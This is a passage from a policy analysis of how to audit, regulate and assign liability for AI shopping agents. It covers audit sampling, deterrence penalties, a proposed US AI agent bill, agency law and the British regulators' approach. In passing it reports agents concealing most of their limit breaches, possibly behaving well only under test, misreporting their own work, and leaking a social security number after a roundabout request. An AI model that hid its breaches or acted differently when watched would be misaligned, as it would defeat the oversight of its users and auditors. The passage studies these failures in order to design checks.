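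Rare breaches can do more damage than common ones. An agent that overspends by $140 in one action out of 100 loses an average of $1.40 per action. An agent that empties a $50,000 account in one action out of 10,000 loses an average of $5 per action, but a sample of 299 actions would have only a 3% chance of including one of these breaches. The auditor should therefore examine every action that is irreversible or involves a large sum, and sample the rest. At the rate in Anthropic's February data, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would take only about three irreversible ones.

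The calculation also requires the sampled actions to be independent of one another, but breaches often occur together. Suppose the agent works in sessions of 100 actions, and a confusing webpage makes it breach the limit throughout one session in 100. The overall rate is still 1%, but an auditor who saved time by reading three whole sessions would read 300 actions and have only a 3% chance of finding a breach.

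Concealment weakens the method further. If an agent reported only 21% of its breaches, as in the module-shadowing trials, an auditor who relied on its reports would need to sample about 1,430 actions instead of 299. If it reported none, no sample would be large enough. An agent might also behave well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Records of its ordinary work are the best protection against this, as long as the agent can't edit them.

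However, ordinary records can't show how an agent would respond to someone trying to deceive it. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email, but sent him the whole email, including the number, when he asked for it. Several researchers also failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. An auditor who only asked for the number directly, or gave up after a few attempts at impersonation, would have concluded that these agents were safe.

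Software that compares every payment with the limit makes sampling unnecessary for overspending, but not for errors of judgement.

### When the truth costs less than a lie

Providers also decide what to declare partly according to what happens if they are caught. A provider that cares only about money will declare a fault truthfully if

penalty > gain from hiding the fault ÷ (chance of an audit × chance that the audit reports the fault)

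Suppose a provider would earn an extra $200,000 by not disclosing that its agent breaches a limit, and has a 10% chance of being audited. The penalty needed to deter the provider depends heavily on the audit's quality.

| Audit | Chance of reporting the fault | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with 299 actions; 1 in 100 breaches the limit | 95% | $2.1 million |
| By an auditor as unreliable as those under Gujarat's old system | 12% | $17 million |
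| Honest, with 299 actions; 1 in 10,000 breaches the limit | 3% | $68 million |

The 12% is right only if the 7% of plants reported as violators were all among the 59% that really were. A small provider could never pay $68 million, so a regulator can't make up for poor audits by raising the penalty alone. Auditing every provider every year would divide all three penalties by ten. California's $2,500 penalty would be too low even if every false statement were detected, unless a court counted each customer as a separate violation.

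The calculation leaves out the cost of telling the truth. Shen and colleagues note that a developer that admits to training on copyrighted material may face a lawsuit that costs more than the penalty for saying nothing. A provider that admits its agent misjudges warranties could face the same problem if customers used the admission to demand refunds. The penalty for hiding the fault has to exceed the cost of those refunds plus the lost sales.

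A regulator could impose a much smaller penalty when a provider promptly corrects its own declaration. Otherwise, a provider that discovered in June that its January declaration had become false would have a reason to keep quiet and hope that the auditor's sample didn't reveal it.

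## Would binding duties and enforced limits do better than disclosure?

If a provider truthfully discloses that its agent favours shops that pay commission, it can pass every audit while the agent still costs users money. A binding duty would forbid the favouritism itself, whether or not anyone had read the disclosure. One detailed American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would let people use agents of their choice on large websites and impose duties on those agents in return.

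### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and a referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is pending. Warner probably changed little of substance after the June draft, since the introduced bill is also 25 pages long and cites the same statutes, and the firm describes the same main provisions in it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

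The June draft would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to let a user's agent manage her account "on the same terms as a user". In Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, compares this requirement to a 1968 decision that made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. The user would have to authorise the agent expressly, for a limited range of actions, and the permission would have to be easy to withdraw.

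The U.S. Senate draft then lists what such an agent must and must not do. Applied to Ana's shopping agent, the main duties would work like this:

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Don't benefit at the user's expense | It can't pick a $480 machine over an equally suitable $300 one because the seller pays commission |
| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | It can't place a $640 order against a $500 limit |
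| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | It should check whether the shop accepts returns |
| Use her data only to provide the service | It can't sell her searches to advertisers |
| Keep real-time records and show them to her on request | She can find out what it bought, and when |
| Don't pass on her authority without her express, specific and revocable permission | It can't let another company's agent use her card unless she agrees |

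Under the bill, no contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent" could waive these duties. This is stricter than ordinary American agency law, which generally lets a human agent profit from a deal if the principal agrees after learning all the important facts.

Ana would also lose an option she might want. Suppose a free agent's bias towards shops that pay commission costs her $20 a year, while an impartial agent charges a $60 annual subscription. She would be $40 better off with the biased agent, but couldn't validly agree to the bias. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

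The rule on passing authority to other agents could also bring back the problem of too many prompts. If an agent uses five outside agents to plan one holiday, its user may have to give five specific permissions and will probably read the fifth request less carefully than the first.

A bigger weakness is that most of the duties fall on the agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. The provider must maintain "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft holds it responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. If an agent with generally good safeguards breaks its duty to Ana by placing a single $640 order, the provider may not have broken any duty of its own.

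### Registration, certifiers and fines

A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could use the platforms' new interfaces. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the requirements, known as self-attestation. The FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not expressly require agents to wait for the result, so an agent that took 400 actions a day could take 72,000 before anyone had checked the provider's declaration.

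*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) nevertheless calls this a registry for "trusted AI agents". A shop or user could easily mistake an entry for a sign of approval, when it only shows that the provider has registered.

Independent certifiers could publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and assess agents against them periodically. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the duties had been met, so a regulator would have to produce evidence that a certified agent hadn't complied. According to Biometric Update's *US senators draft legislation targets privacy safety of AI agents*, this is neither an absolute safe harbour nor blanket approval by the FTC. The presumption may make little difference in court, where the FTC would normally have to prove a violation anyway. It could matter more if the FTC has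 few staff and investigates only uncertified agents.

The draft tries to keep certifiers independent by excluding any that get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform. But a certifier that earned 30% of its revenue from each of three providers would qualify, even though 90% of its revenue came from companies it was supposed to judge. It would have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose and paid.

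It is also uncertain whether anyone could carry out all these assessments. The draft treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so hobbyists would have to register too. If 2,000 of them did and a thorough test cost $6,000, testing all their agents would cost $12 million. The draft provides no money for this, so the FTC would probably have to accept paperwork from most of them instead of a test.

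The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the duties, and platforms could then block its agents. But according to CyberScoop, the FTC could not bar a platform from dealing with providers that fail to meet the standards. Even if a user withdraws her consent, the draft allows the platform to deny the agent access but does not explicitly require it to. The FTC would have to set up a way to notify the platform promptly of the withdrawal, and its rules might add a requirement to deny access.

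Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the website to be the user. Several agents in the 2025 survey by Staufer and colleagues already worked this way. A provider might keep its agent in the browser instead of using the official interface to avoid the new duties.

The fines could be large. Courts could treat a violation like a breach of an FTC consumer protection rule. The maximum civil penalty for such a breach is a little over $50,000 if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The draft counts each affected user separately, so an agent that cheated 1,400 users could expose its provider to about $70 million. In theory, that would be enough to deter the provider in the earlier example whose rare breaches an auditor had only a 3% chance of finding. Users could complain to the FTC, but the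 draft gives them no right to sue.

### Why loyalty, and how anyone would check it

The argument for a duty of loyalty is based on how much an agent can do. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary is someone legally required to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. The law restricts what the trustee may do, rather than giving the child more information, because the child can't supervise the trustee.

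Ana is in a similar position when her agent compares 300 coffee machines in a few seconds. The experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest suggest that telling her about a commission might not help. A duty of loyalty would instead make the provider responsible for removing a bias that it understands much better than she does.

A general duty can also cover situations that nobody listed in advance. Ana may think to set a spending limit but not to forbid her agent from buying an extended warranty she doesn't need, or from telling a shop how much she is willing to pay. If either would earn the provider money at her expense, the duty would apply without a separate rule.

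However, loyalty is much harder to verify than a spending limit. An auditor can see that an agent recommended the $480 machine, but can't tell from the price whether the agent chose it for its quality or for the commission. Even the agent's reasoning may not settle this, since agents have given inaccurate reports of their own work.

An auditor could test an agent for disloyalty by sending it the same 200 shopping requests with a shop's commission switched on and then off, changing nothing else. If the commission made no difference, the agent might still choose the shop 60% of the time with it and 45% without it, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 400 tests. Such a result would be good evidence of bias overall, though it wouldn't prove that Ana's own purchase was disloyal.

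The provider would have to give the auditor access to its systems for this test, which could still miss some kinds of bias. If the provider had trained the model on examples that favoured its partners, the preference might remain even with the commission switched off. The auditor would then see no difference between the two sets of results and wrongly conclude that the agent was loyal.

The duty of care has a different problem, which is that it compares software with "an ordinarily prudent person". An agent that misjudges one warranty in eight might do better than most people who buy coffee machines but worse than a professional buyer, and the bill doesn't settle which comparison applies. A duty of loyalty alone wouldn't have prevented the errors of Anthropic's vending machine, which sold metal cubes at a loss although no one had designed it to favour the customers.

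### What a declaration does if nobody reads it

When an agent exceeds its authority, a court may have to decide whether its principal must pay anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine criticises the AI AGENT Act for not addressing this question or how to divide the losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. The Act would set up a working group to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", so its drafters evidently knew about the problem. Until Congress acts, liability depends largely on older law, under which a declaration can matter even if nobody has opened it.

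The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of U.S. agency law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's order as Ana's own. A federal law on electronic signatures allows software to form contracts, but only if its action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. Courts may well borrow the rules for human agents to decide when it is.

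Those rules start with actual authority. A human agent has actual authority to take an action if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to take it. With software, a court would probably look at the instructions instead of asking what the program believed. Ana set a limit of $500 per order, so her agent had no actual authority to place the $640 order.

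The shop might still hold Ana to the order through apparent authority. It would have to show that something Ana did led it to reasonably believe the agent had permission. For example, she might have connected the agent to her account and paid for a $620 order in March without complaint. The agent's statement that it could spend $1,000 would not be enough, because Ana didn't make it.

A declaration of the $500 limit would undermine the shop's argument even if nobody there had read it, because under the Restatement a person has notice of a fact once they receive an effective notification of it. If the declaration arrived with the order, through a channel the shop had agreed to use, the shop would bear the loss instead of Ana.

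If the shop had to take back an opened $640 machine and could resell it for only $540, it would lose $100. That gives it a reason to have its software check the limits it receives, but also a reason to avoid receiving them. A law could remove the second incentive by barring shops that refuse standard declarations from relying on apparent authority.

If the agent didn't reveal that it was acting for anyone, Ana would be an undisclosed principal. She would normally still be a party to the contract if she had authorised the purchase. But she couldn't use a limit the shop had never seen to escape a larger purchase if the shop, had it known about her, would reasonably have believed the agent had authority to make it. A limit therefore protects her more if she declares it.

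Different rules apply to false statements, as the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada shows. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and that causes them a loss. *Who Owns the Agent?* concludes from the case that a company is responsible for the software that acts on its website. The decision does not bind other courts, but companies will find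 it hard to blame their software in similar cases.

The correct policy on the other page didn't protect Air Canada, because Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. If a shop's agent promises Ana free returns, the shop probably couldn't avoid liability by pointing to a correct statement in its terms. A provider whose agent makes a false promise about itself would be in a similar position.

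However, Moffatt won because he had read the false statement and relied on it. If a provider falsely declares that its agent checks every return policy, and Ana never reads the declaration, she will have trouble showing that it caused her loss. She might still have a claim if the statement was a promise in her contract. So the law can hold a shop to a correct limit that it received but didn't read, while giving a user little compensation for a false statement that she didn't read. The second result is harsher because ordinary users have less time and expertise than shops.

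Regulators are in a better position, since the FTC can act against a deceptive statement without proving that each customer relied on it.

### The British approach

Britain has so far relied on existing law. Its competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what its members expect of companies that sell such agents.

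The competition regulator had already been more specific about responsibility in March. CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses to refund Ana for a faulty machine, the shop can't send her to the agent's provider. The shop could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate her.

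The March guidance gives a much clearer answer than the AI AGENT Act, but it concerns agents that businesses use on their customers. If Ana's own agent overspends, the comparison with an employee doesn't determine whether she, the shop or the provider should pay.

The CMA (2026) came closer to addressing that question in November, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain. It said that terms should not contain surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong", and that users must be able to control the agent easily. Meta had told the regulator about the launch several weeks earlier, and made its terms fairer after the two discussed them. The regulator read the contract on everyone's behalf and could threaten a fine if Meta ignored its objections, which is more protection than two careful readers in 1,000 could provide.

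The CMA also encourages users to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards. This is sensible, but the evidence on permission prompts suggests many people will not do it. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

### Three responses to an agent that overspends

Disclosure, enforced limits and liability do different things about the same $640 order.

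| Response | What it prevents | What it reveals | Whom it compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration of the $500 limit | Orders that the clerk notices and stops | What the agent is permitted to spend | Nobody directly, though it may shift the loss from Ana to the shop |
| A payment token with a $500 maximum | Any payment above $500, if the figure is right | That the agent tried to overspend, if the payment service reports it | Nobody |
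| Liability for the excess | Some overspending, if the provider expects to pay for it | Possibly the cause, if a claim leads to an investigation | Ana or the shop, if they claim successfully |

Suppose there are 1,000 such orders, each $140 over the limit, or $140,000 in total. With the invented probabilities used earlier, a declaration alone would lead clerks to stop about 68 orders and prevent about $9,500 of overspending. Payment tokens would stop 900 orders and prevent $126,000. The remaining $14,000 of overspending would come from tokens with the wrong figure, perhaps because software had misinterpreted what the customer wanted.

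Liability could compensate the customers whose tokens were wrong, but many of them wouldn't claim. If a claim takes three hours and Ana values her time at $30 an hour, claiming $140 costs her $90 and is worthwhile only if she has at least a 64% chance of winning. If just one customer in ten claimed and won, the provider would pay $14 for every $140 of harm and would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Automatic refunds or fines for each affected user would give it a stronger financial reason to prevent harm.

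Banks' existing refund rules may not help. US protection against unauthorised debit payments generally doesn't cover payments made by someone the customer gave her card to, until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unsettled whether software counts as such a person. Ana might argue that she only authorised payments up to $500, and the bank might reply that she had given her agent the card.

There is a good case for making the provider pay when its agent exceeds a spending limit that the user set in the provider's product. The provider can usually build that limit into a payment token cheaply, whereas Ana can't redesign the agent and the shop may not know the limit. The rule should require Ana to return the $640 machine or pay the full price, because otherwise she could keep a machine she wanted anyway and claim $140 back.

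The error may also come from another company's model that the provider used. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, identifies gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. A provider that has to compensate thousands of users for a fault in the model may be unable to recover the money from the developer, or to pay at all. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* describes a possible remedy, requiring organisations that deploy certain high-risk systems to buy insurance or contribute to a compensation fund. This would protect victims if the company went bankrupt, but insurers would need reliable records of past errors to set fair premiums.

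All three responses work best when the user has set a price limit, but users often don't. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks her agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. She gave no limit that could be declared or put in a token, and the agent arguably did as she asked. A duty of care might help if her last five hotels had cost between $150 and $220 a night and the agent booked one for $600, since a prudent assistant would have asked first. If she had never used the agent to book a hotel before, a court would have much less evidence of what she was willing to pay.
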